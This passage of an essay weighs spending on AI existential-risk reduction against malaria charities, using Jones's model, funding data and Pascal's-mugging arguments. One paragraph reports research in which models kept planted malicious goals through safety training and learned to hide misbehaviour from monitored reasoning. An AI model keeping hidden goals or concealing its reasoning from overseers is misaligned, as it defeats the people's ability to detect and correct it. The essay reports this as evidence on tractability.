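u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *c* × u′(*c*) gives

*x*/*c* = [−δ′(*x*) × *x*/δ(*x*)] × δ(*x*) × [β*V*/(u′(*c*) × *c*)]

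The left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. The three factors on the right are the effectiveness of spending, the risk and the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

Jones first tries some rough numbers. He assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, so effectiveness is 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1%. The average American's remaining life is worth about $10 million, or 180 times the $56,000 an American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%.

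His full model has a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best share drops to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The risk, for example, could be anything from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

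The cases where the best spending is zero are the most interesting for the charge of mugging. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones tests for this roughly by multiplying what people would give up to eliminate the avoidable part of the risk by a measure of how effective spending is over the ten years. In the baseline case, people would give up 0.6 of a year's GDP and the effectiveness measure is 5, so the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety and people should spend it.

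If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same dollar removes a tenth as much risk. It buys only 30 cents' worth of safety, so people should keep the dollar. Solving the model without the approximation puts the cutoff for worthwhile spending at a risk of about 0.24%. The cutoff depends on how much risk the money can remove, so if a year's GDP could remove 99% of the avoidable risk instead of half, some spending would be worthwhile even at 0.1%.

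In Bostrom's story, Pascal hands over his wallet for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a vast reward. The people in Jones's model face a danger ten trillion times more probable, yet they would keep their money because the available remedies are too weak. Their reasoning may have flaws, but large stakes have not made the probability irrelevant to it.

### A problem with the 15.8%

Jones's headline figure seems wrong, at least in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 1.58 years' income and removes a third of a percentage point of risk. By Jones's own figures, the life that remains after ten years is worth roughly 120 years' income today, so the cut in risk is worth about 0.4 years' income, or about a quarter of what it costs.

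The model appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Counting the cost of all ten divides the value of the first dollar by ten, so at a risk of 1% that dollar buys only about 30 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is nothing. The risk would have to be 10% to restore the 15.8% figure. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, and the simulation results Gilson reports are the same as the draft's.

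The more modest claim, that the United States spends far too little, may well survive. On the same correction, the rough 1.8% becomes 1.8% of a single year's income, or 0.18% a year for ten years. That is still about $56 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI below $100 million a year. Jones's comparison with Covid-19 points the same way. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At that rate, a 1% risk would merit about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. (Jones doesn't claim that the Covid-19 spending was optimal.)

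A tenfold error is enough to change Jones's recommended spending from a sixth of the economy to nothing, whereas Bostrom's advice stayed the same when his calculation was off by a factor of ten billion. This sensitivity makes it hard to set a precise budget, but we should expect it of a calculation whose result depends on evidence.

### Comparison with malaria charities

A cost-benefit test shows only that a programme is worth more than it costs. Many programmes pass that test, so passing it doesn't show that existential risk should come before other causes. A donor wants to know whether the same money would do more good elsewhere.

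GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives costs of between $3,500 and $5,500 per life saved for the four programmes that this charity evaluator recommends most highly. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To do as well, $1 billion spent on existential risk has to cut the probability of extinction by

200,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000024

which is 0.0024 percentage points, or about one in 41,000. GiveWell's cheapest and dearest programmes would move this figure to 0.0035 and 0.0022 points. Counting years of life would nearly double it, because these charities mostly save young children, who may have 60 years ahead of them, while the average person has about half that.

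The table compares the break-even with several estimates of what $1 billion achieves. It divides Shulman and Thornley's 0.1 and 0.5 points evenly across their $400 billion and uses their figure of five billion deaths per catastrophe.

| $1 billion, according to | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Living people saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even with a $5,000 charity | 0.0024 | 200,000 | $5,000 |
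| Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound | 0.001 | 82,000 | $12,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, better estimate | 0.00125 | 62,500 | $16,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious estimate | 0.00025 | 12,500 | $80,000 |
| Jones's baseline, first $1 billion | 0.000011 | 900 | $1,100,000 |

None of these estimates beats the malaria charities. Greaves and MacAskill's comes closest, and because it is only a lower bound, the true value could easily be better than the charities'. Shulman and Thornley's figures are averages over a package that is mostly pandemic defence, and the AI part may do better or worse. Someone who thinks that $1 billion of AI safety work would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points should expect to save lives at about $120 each, and should put existential risk first by a wide margin even if future people count for nothing. So the capped argument can put existential risk first, but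 only on fairly optimistic assumptions about how much each dollar reduces the risk.

Gregory Lewis reached a similar conclusion several years earlier in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He was responding to people who value improving existing lives but not creating new happy ones, and who had concluded that extinction risk need not concern them. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a project costing $1 billion a year that would cut that risk by a hundredth, to 0.99%. For a population of 7.6 billion with an average of 32.5 years left to live, his model gave a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

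That mean makes the project look somewhat less cost-effective than it is. Lewis expected each $1 billion to save about 330,000 years of life, or about $3,000 per year of life. The figures differ because averaging the cost per year of life gives great weight to cases in which the money does almost nothing. A donor who wants to save as many years as possible should use the $3,000 figure.

Neither figure is close to the charities' cost of about $83 per year of life, which assumes that $5,000 saves a child with 60 years to live. If the risk over the century were 10%, as many people now think it is for AI, Lewis's cost would fall to about $300 a year, still several times the charities'. Lewis thought that existential-risk work was good value by the standards of health care in rich countries but probably not the best available. He added that people who think the risk is unusually high, or easy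 to reduce, might find their best opportunities there.

On these figures, an American official who counts only American lives has a good reason to fund AI safety ahead of many road and environmental rules, because it saves those lives more cheaply. The official is willing to pay $7 million to save a life, which is 1,400 times what GiveWell's charities need. Spending $10 billion on AI safety would have to cut the risk by 0.0015 percentage points to satisfy the official. It would have to cut the risk by 0.024 percentage points, about 16 times as much, to satisfy a donor who counts every living person equally and could give to malaria nets instead.

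### What living people stand to gain from AI

Counting only living people also weakens the case for slowing AI down. In slides from November 2025, Jones asks what one-time risk of killing everyone people would accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year. The answer depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If it falls slowly, they would accept a 33% risk. If it falls faster, they would accept 2% or less, because the extra consumption would be worth too little to them to justify a larger risk of death.

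But AI might also cure diseases. If it halved death rates, even people who care little for extra consumption would accept an existential risk of about 25%, because they will die of something anyway, and from a purely selfish point of view it makes no difference whether that is cancer or AI.

Whether people die of cancer or from AI matters enormously to anyone who cares whether there are people afterwards, since cancer doesn't end the human race. A longtermist and a selfish 60-year-old might agree on funding AI safety research but disagree completely about whether to delay AI for ten years. The two policies are also hard to separate. The economist Danial Lashkari notes in his comments on Jones's paper (Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*) that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops.

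### Guesses, multiplication and asteroids

An obvious objection is that the inputs are guesses. Lashkari points out that Covid-19 plainly killed individual people and that we knew what the countermeasures cost, whereas with AI both the danger and the remedies are vaguer. He also doubts the surveys of AI researchers that Jones relies on, because people overstate small probabilities and their answers depend on how a question is worded.

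Shulman and Thornley reply that their estimates needn't be accurate, since it is often enough for a risk to exceed some low value. This reply is fair for the baseline risk but weaker for the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 points, at which the package passes their conservative test by a factor of only 1.6. If the package reduced risk by only 0.05 points, it would fail that test, although it would pass comfortably with the $11.8 million value of life and the 3% discount rate.

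This is still an expected-value calculation, as a critic might object, but capping the stakes largely prevents tiny probabilities from justifying large spending. At $7 million each, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth $2.3 quadrillion, so a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of saving them is worth only 23 cents.

The cap doesn't improve a small donor's odds, though. At the break-even rate, a $5,000 gift has a one in 8.2 billion chance of saving everybody.

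Another doubt is whether the loss of everyone is just the sum of the individual losses. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) checks this against government spending on asteroid defense. She roughly estimates that American efforts to find and deflect asteroids have cost about $3 billion and halved a risk of 2.4 in a million a year. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at $0.75 million each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million.

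One explanation, that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths, seems unlikely, since only 9% of Americans in a survey Chevalier cites thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Her other explanations are more plausible. People find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone else for free, so each country waits for another to pay. The problem is worse with AI, because a country that holds back may lose business to one that doesn't.

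Shulman and Thornley count only American benefits against American costs, so on their figures the package is still worth buying even if every other country contributes nothing. Measures that cost too much for one country, such as cutting risk by a further 0.1 percentage points for $1 trillion, could be worthwhile for a group of countries that agreed to share the cost.

### Refuges

Shulman and Thornley want governments to go no further than cost-benefit analysis supports. They argue that a policy built on the overwhelming importance of future generations would tax living people heavily for minuscule reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. They think longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit, because the best measures for protecting the future also save present lives cheaply, and each further measure adds less than the one before.

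They illustrate this with two defences against engineered germs. Suppose there is a 10% risk that such a germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% risk that an outbreak of that size becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first risk, and an early-warning network would halve the second. Either defence alone would cut the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only 0.25 more.

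Refuges are an exception. A refuge is a large, well-stocked shelter where a few thousand people might survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. For someone who counts only people alive today, it saves a few thousand out of eight billion, and hardly any government would build one on that basis. For a longtermist, those few thousand could be worth more than everyone who died. Preventing nuclear war is also a much higher priority for a government that counts only the living than for a longtermist. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the risk that such a war permanently ends humanity's prospects at only 0.1%.

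Shulman and Thornley respond by counting what people would pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice has already done this, counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year to protect later generations, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. They argue that longtermists should try to raise that figure by persuasion and should not lobby for more spending than it supports.

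This is sensible politics, but it concedes the objection. The $5 comes from people who already care about future generations, so the interests of the living justify paying for the refuge only if some of the living are persuaded that later generations matter. Shulman and Thornley are hopeful that people can be persuaded. In one survey they cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that life in the future would be much better than it is now.

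## What tractability and neglectedness add

If only living people count, reducing existential risk takes priority over malaria nets when each dollar removes enough of the risk, but most of the estimates above fall short of that. Defenders of AI safety usually add that the problem is tractable, meaning that extra effort would solve a useful part of it, and neglected, meaning that few other people are working on it. Both sound like practical reasons that don't depend on astronomical stakes.

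### The formula

The usual way to make them precise comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide by a careers-advice charity that builds on work by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It splits the value of working on a problem into three factors:

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability (the guide's word is "solvability") = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
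- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When we multiply importance, tractability and neglectedness, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar, which is the number a donor who maximises expected value wants to know. Tractability and neglectedness are therefore inputs to an expected-value estimate and can't replace it. They are useful because people find the three factors easier to guess separately than the whole.

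The probability of making a difference also remains in the calculation. 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as solving a tenth of it for certain. By the same rule, a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as solving one ten-quadrillionth of it for certain.

Neglectedness doesn't rule out the mugger either. Nobody else is funding him, so his cause is about as neglected as a cause can be, and the first dollar he receives is an infinite percentage increase in funding. 80,000 Hours avoids this sort of result by assuming that at least $1 million already goes to any problem, unless a thorough search has shown otherwise.

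### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10% risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. Eliminating the risk would save 800 million lives in expectation. Suppose also that a 1% rise in resources removes 0.01% of the risk (0.01% of the 10%), the effectiveness Jones assumed in his rough calculation. The 1% rise then saves 80,000 lives in expectation.

If the world already spends $500 million on the problem, a 1% increase costs $5 million, or about $62 per life saved. If it already spends $50 billion, the same 1% increase costs $500 million, or $6,250 per life. Malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000, which is far more than the first figure but slightly less than the second, so the ranking depends on how neglected the problem is.

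The table shows the result with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives in place of the 8 billion. It also shows the result if tractability is a thousand times lower, so that a 1% rise in resources removes only 0.00001% of the risk.

| Existing spending | Tractability | Cost per life, 8 billion counted | Cost per life, 10¹⁶ counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | As assumed | $62 | 0.005 cents |
| $50 billion | As assumed | $6,250 | 0.5 cents |
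| $500 million | 1,000 times lower | $62,500 | 5 cents |
| $50 billion | 1,000 times lower | $6.25 million | $5 |

In the last column, existential risk comes out ahead every time. Under the original tractability assumption, the malaria charities would catch up only once the field was spending $50 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Someone who counts 10¹⁶ lives can still mention that AI safety is neglected and tractable, but neither fact changes the result of the comparison with malaria. Tractability and neglectedness can change that result only when scale is limited.

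Tractability and neglectedness still help a longtermist choose between existential risks. Extinction would mean the loss of the same 10¹⁶ lives whether AI or an engineered germ caused it, so that number doesn't affect the choice, and the more tractable or more neglected problem comes first.

80,000 Hours say they take a longtermist perspective, but their scoring table is much closer to capped stakes than that suggests. It treats a cut of one percentage point in extinction risk as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. Counting only people now alive, who have about 32 years left on average, one point is worth some 2.7 billion years of life, or less than three years of that benefit. Counting 10¹⁶ future people who live a century each, one point is worth 10¹⁶ years of life, or ten million years of that benefit. 80,000 Hours call these exchange rates extremely uncertain and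 warn that the table is somewhat out of date. Still, because the table keeps scale within bounds, its other scores can change the order of causes.

### How fast returns diminish

The worked example assumed that a 1% rise in resources removes the same share of the risk in a $500 million field as in a $50 billion one. If every dollar did the same amount of good no matter how much had already been spent, a 1% rise in the larger field would remove a hundred times as much risk, and crowding wouldn't matter.

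80,000 Hours think that returns are most likely logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the last. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, gives the tractability factor some theoretical basis by modelling research problems when nobody knows how hard they are. This kind of ignorance produces diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 20% chance that making advanced AI safe will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, a 20% chance that it will cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, and so on. A field that has spent $1 billion without success can buy a 20% chance of success with its next $9 billion. The next 20% costs $90 billion, so each dollar buys a tenth as much.

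This also deals with the worry that safety might be all or nothing, so that small additions to the budget achieve nothing. If we don't know where the threshold is, each addition has some chance of crossing it, so the expected return rises smoothly with the budget even though the actual return jumps at the threshold. But most donors' money will turn out to have been either unnecessary or not enough, so each donor again has only a small probability of making a difference.

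Real returns may diminish more slowly. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, modelled GiveWell's opportunities with a flatter curve, where the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.375. On that curve, a hundredfold increase in spending divides the value of an extra dollar by 5.6. The cost per life in the worked example rises from $62 to only about $350, so existential risk work saves lives more cheaply than malaria nets in the crowded field as well as the empty one. The ranking flips only if the power is above about 0.95, which means nearly logarithmic returns.

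It is not obvious that neglectedness deserves the weight people give it. *Against neglectedness* makes this complaint about 80,000 Hours in particular. I think the question is how quickly good opportunities run out, and nobody has measured that for AI safety.

### Money and people

AI safety used to be extremely neglected. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. The grantmaking platform Manifund keeps a running list of 13 funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

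More than half of that comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

These totals are rough. They count some money twice because one funder gives to another. The second-largest entry for 2026 is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. As of 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area, and its programme also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. But the list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

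The table compares the totals with those for other causes. Most of the comparison figures come from 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, and the global health figure comes from their guide to the formula.

| Cause | Yearly spending |
|---|---|
| AI safety, 13 funders, 2025 | $570 million |
| AI safety, same funders, 2026 (expected) | $1.85 billion |
| Ending factory farming, philanthropy | $400 million |
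| Preventing pandemics, philanthropy | $1 billion |
| Preventing worst-case pandemics, all sources | Probably under $10 billion |
| Climate change, philanthropy | $6–10 billion |
| Overseas development aid | Under $200 billion |
| Global health | About $300 billion |
| Climate change, all finance | $1.6 trillion |

AI safety still gets far less money than climate change or global health. But it now gets more than four times as much as the campaign against factory farming, and apparently more philanthropic money than pandemic prevention. A donor who went by neglectedness alone would fund work against factory farming.

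On the 80,000 Hours scale, two points represent a factor of ten. AI safety has therefore lost between four and five points of neglectedness since 2017. The organization regards a four-point gap between two problems as reasonably good evidence that one is the better choice, so this is a big change for a case that relied on neglectedness.

In the worked example, the cost of saving a life is existing spending divided by 8 million, or about $1 at the 2017 level, $71 at the 2025 level and $230 at the 2026 level. However, the example treats the budget as a single payment, whereas real budgets recur. If funders have to keep up the 1% rise for ten years to remove 0.01% of the risk, every figure is ten times higher, and saving a life costs about $2,300 at the 2026 level. This is still about half the malaria charities' cost per life. If the risk were 1% instead of 10%, the cost would be $23,000.

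The number of people has grown more slowly than the funding. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author had counted 400 in 2022. The author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess. One reader noticed that each new edition revises the earlier years upward, which suggests that the current total may be 50–100% too low. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* suggests that a few thousand people work on major AI risks of all kinds. By comparison, The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000.

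With 1,100 workers, a 10% risk and the tractability assumed above, one more worker has about a one in 1.1 million chance of averting the catastrophe, close to the one in a million used earlier for a career in AI safety. If there are actually 3,000 workers, the chance is about one in three million.

The technical workforce has been growing by about 21% a year, while funding is set to more than triple in 2026. When money grows this much faster than staff, some of it will go to higher salaries and more computing power for existing staff, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for both. Coefficient Giving also reports having more promising projects than people to work on them. An extra researcher may therefore add considerably more than extra donations equal to the average salary.

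### Estimates of risk reduction per dollar

Everything above depends on the assumption that 1% more resources would remove 0.01% of the risk. Direct evidence for this is hard to get. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ways of setting a standard for grants. It rules out randomised trials because we have only one world, and considers natural experiments unlikely. It recommends estimating what a project produces along the way and running sanity checks, with expert intuition "in moderation".

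So far, people have produced mostly expert intuition. Lewis borrowed the tractability figure in his estimate from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who were writing about biosecurity. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. It models how many microdooms an extra worker averts as the field approaches an ideal size, but the user has to supply both the ideal size and the risk reduction available at that size. The paper calls its models "extremely naive and simple".

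Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that research to speed up the response to new pathogens would cost about $200 trillion per world saved. Divided among 8 billion people, that is $25,000 each, five times what malaria charities need to save a life. Cotra thought the figure conservative and expected AI work to do better. She was already confident that her colleagues in global health could spend a huge sum on good things that were nothing like a Pascal's mugging, and she made the estimate to find out whether the longtermists could spend that much too.

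*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* gives a more hopeful estimate. If spending $234 billion would cut existential risk by one percentage point, it would save living people more cheaply than GiveWell's charities do. Toby Ord puts the risk before 2100 at about 16%, and the writer thinks this much money could lower it to 15%, since the top priorities were receiving less than $300 million a year when the piece was written.

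We can check this against the worked example. Over ten years, $234 billion would multiply yearly spending by about 79. With logarithmic returns and the same tractability, this would remove about 4% of the risk, or 0.7 of the 16 percentage points. Each life saved would then cost about $4,200, about the same as for the malaria charities. The claim isn't outlandish, but a full-point cut would require tractability about 50% higher than the example assumes.

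People also use such estimates to argue that the field is underfunded, which is easier to establish. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) takes Jones's figures to imply that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times the roughly $100 million that the world spent in 2024. That baseline looks too low, because Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year. Even after the correction to Jones's rough calculation, the recommended sum is about $56 billion a year, or 30 times the expected spending for 2026. But Jones uses a US government value for a life, which is far more than a malaria charity spends to save one.

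### Neglected because it is hard?

A problem can be neglected because sensible people looked at it and gave up. 80,000 Hours give the example of ageing, which in some way causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes work on its underlying causes, partly because many scientists believe they are very hard to do anything about. 80,000 Hours accept that neglect is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons.

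The bad reason they usually give for this neglect is that society undervalues future generations, but that doesn't help someone who counts only living people. If AI safety work saves living people for $62 or even $2,300 each, that person has to explain why governments, which will pay millions to save a life, haven't already funded it. The best explanation is probably that each country waits for another to pay, as with asteroid defence. This is a bad reason in the required sense because it would keep spending low even if the work were effective.

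In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace, which 80,000 Hours cites, 70% of AI researchers wanted more priority for safety research. Most of them also said that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend, was "harder" or "much harder" than other problems in AI. They seem to think the field is both neglected and difficult.

Safety research gives mixed evidence about tractability. Anthropic researchers trained models to have simple malicious goals, then gave them the best available safety training. The models appeared harmless afterwards but kept the goals. OpenAI researchers penalised models for thinking about misbehaviour in their written reasoning, and the models sometimes learned to hide the thoughts and misbehave anyway. These results are useful, because a developer who knows that a method fails can stop relying on it. But they show how hard the problem is, and it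 would be odd to say that they removed much of the risk. Tractability could even be negative for some projects, if safety work speeds up dangerous AI.

Optimists also appeal to history. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists past projects in which a few thousand talented people made progress on a major technical problem. The staffing estimates came from ChatGPT, but the more serious problem is that such lists favour projects that worked, because those are the ones we remember. The author concedes that the right comparison is hard to pick, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone.

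Policy might be more tractable than research, and some people think that only stopping AI development would reduce the risk. A company that halts a training run for safety reasons shows that halting is possible. How much risk this removes depends on whether competitors halt too, and on whether anyone uses the time to fix what was wrong. The same is true of voluntary promises. Dario Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development is evidence that at least one chief executive sees a reason to slow down, but it hasn't changed the incentive to race.

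Some defenders respond to the growth in funding by pointing to neglected work within the field. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that a popular cause may contain good approaches that hardly anyone is trying, and 80,000 Hours says that many AI risks other than loss of control each have tens of people working on them. This is reasonable advice for someone choosing a project, but it doesn't help rank causes, because any cause looks neglected if it is divided finely enough. Malaria research surely has neglected approaches too.

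Funding for AI safety may grow a lot. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate that new philanthropic fortunes could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year, only part of which would go to AI safety. If AI safety got a tenth of the lower figure, spending on it would triple to about $5.5 billion a year, and a life would cost about $6,900 on the ten-year version of the worked example. A donor who counts only living people, and who chose AI safety because it was neglected, should then go back to funding malaria nets unless the new money had also led to the discovery of better things to fund.

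## Robustness to model error

So far, the choice between AI safety and malaria nets has depended on how much risk a dollar removes, which nobody has measured. Defenders of existential-risk work often reply that their case is "robust". Some mean that the estimates still favour it after properly allowing for error. Others mean that many different models favour it, so no single model has to be right.

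### Shrinking large estimates

A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky uses this example in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. Its formula would give the first restaurant (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97 stars and the second (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 = 4.70.

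Karnofsky wants donors to start with a prior, which is a probability distribution for how much good similar actions usually do, and then update it on the estimate of a charity's impact. The rougher the estimate, the less they should update. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the adjusted value is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance.

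Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A mugger makes an offer with an estimated value of X, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of X too. The weights are then 1 and 1/X², so

adjusted value = (1 × 0 + 1/X² × X) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(1 + X²)

An offer of 1 is worth 0.5, an offer of 10 about 0.1, and an offer of 1,000 about 0.001. Above 1, the more the mugger promises, the less his offer is worth. Multiplying the estimate by a small fixed number doesn't have this effect. Someone who thinks the estimate is 99.99% likely to be nonsense still values an offer of X at 0.0001X, which the mugger can make as large as he likes by raising X.

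*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives another reason to distrust the largest estimate on a list. People who choose the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because that estimate is likely to have erred upwards. If ten causes are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors of the same size, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Donors who pick existential risk because it has the highest estimate should expect some disappointment of this kind.

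### Why the prior matters

Karnofsky's result depends heavily on his bell-curve prior, which has very thin tails. Ten standard deviations from the mean, the curve is e⁻⁵⁰ (about 2 × 10⁻²²) times as high as at its peak. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* objects that anyone who starts with this prior has practically ruled out enormous benefits before looking at any evidence.

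Suppose an offer is worth either X or nothing, so its expected value is X times the probability that it is genuine. To show the effect of a heavier tail, the table compares Karnofsky's formula with two priors under which that probability falls more slowly as X grows.

| Promise (X) | Karnofsky's formula | Probability falls as 1/X | Probability falls as 1/√X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.2 |
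| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1,000 |

If the probability that the mugger delivers a payoff of X falls more slowly than 1/X as X grows, he can always make the expected value of his offer high enough by promising more. The mugger in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" did this once he offered benefits produced by magic instead of money.

Karnofsky says, partly correctly, that his argument also works with a log-normal prior, where the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has a long upper tail that raises its average. Suppose the logarithm has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is as large as the logarithm of the estimate. As the promise grows, its adjusted value then approaches the prior's average, 1.65, instead of zero. The donor learns almost nothing from a wild promise, which is still enough to defeat the mugger.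 Toby Ord objected in the comments that a log-normal distribution is wrong for the mugger's case, and Karnofsky replied that most of his argument doesn't depend on that choice.

We shouldn't choose a prior just because it avoids Pascal's Mugging. Some claims of enormous benefit have decent evidence. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* gives the example of asteroids. One as big as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once in 100 million years, a probability of one in a million per century. With a population of ten billion, removing that risk for a century would save about 10,000 living people in expectation. A search that cost about $100 million ruled out an imminent impact, at about $10,000 per life saved. Malaria nets save a life for $5,000, so the search is at least as cost-effective if humanity's future is worth at least as much as the lives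 of everyone alive today.

We know roughly how often asteroids hit, so the error is small and Karnofsky's method would shrink the estimate very little. Estimates for AI safety have no such record behind them, so they should shrink more. How much more depends on a prior that nobody knows how to choose. But Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety, a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe per $1 billion, is already a cautious lower bound, so a donor shouldn't discount it again for uncertainty it already reflects.

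Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue to test whether Pascal can protect himself by allowing for errors in his own probabilities. In the example, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart. Whatever he guesses, their average chance of being honest is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks for Pascal's guess and offers one and a half times the reward that would make the deal break even.

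If Pascal guesses that the probability of the mugger keeping his promise is 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ happy days. Using the true average probability, this offer is worth 0.75 happy days, so Pascal should keep his wallet, which is worth one happy day. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are worth about 7,500, and Pascal should pay. Allowing for error therefore makes Pascal refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest.

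Russell also tries a model in which Pascal's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. He reports that Pascal should cut an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of 225, which is enough for him to refuse a hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one. That factor looks wrong, because on the distributions Russell describes, the true probability behind such an estimate averages about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², so Pascal should raise his estimate slightly. The heavy tail is again the reason, since rare cases in which the true probability is far higher dominate the average. Russell's main conclusion still holds, because any discount of this kind is finite and a large enough offer overcomes it.

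When an argument for reducing existential risk doesn't resemble Pascal's mugging, a finite discount for model error can decide whether the intervention is worthwhile. Halving the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package is enough to make it fail their conservative test, whereas dividing Bostrom's conservative estimate by 100 still leaves a million lives.

### When the argument for safety is wrong

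Allowing for error can also make a danger look worse. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

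Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. Then P(X) is roughly 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure. With 8.2 billion people alive, that means about 8,200 expected deaths instead of eight.

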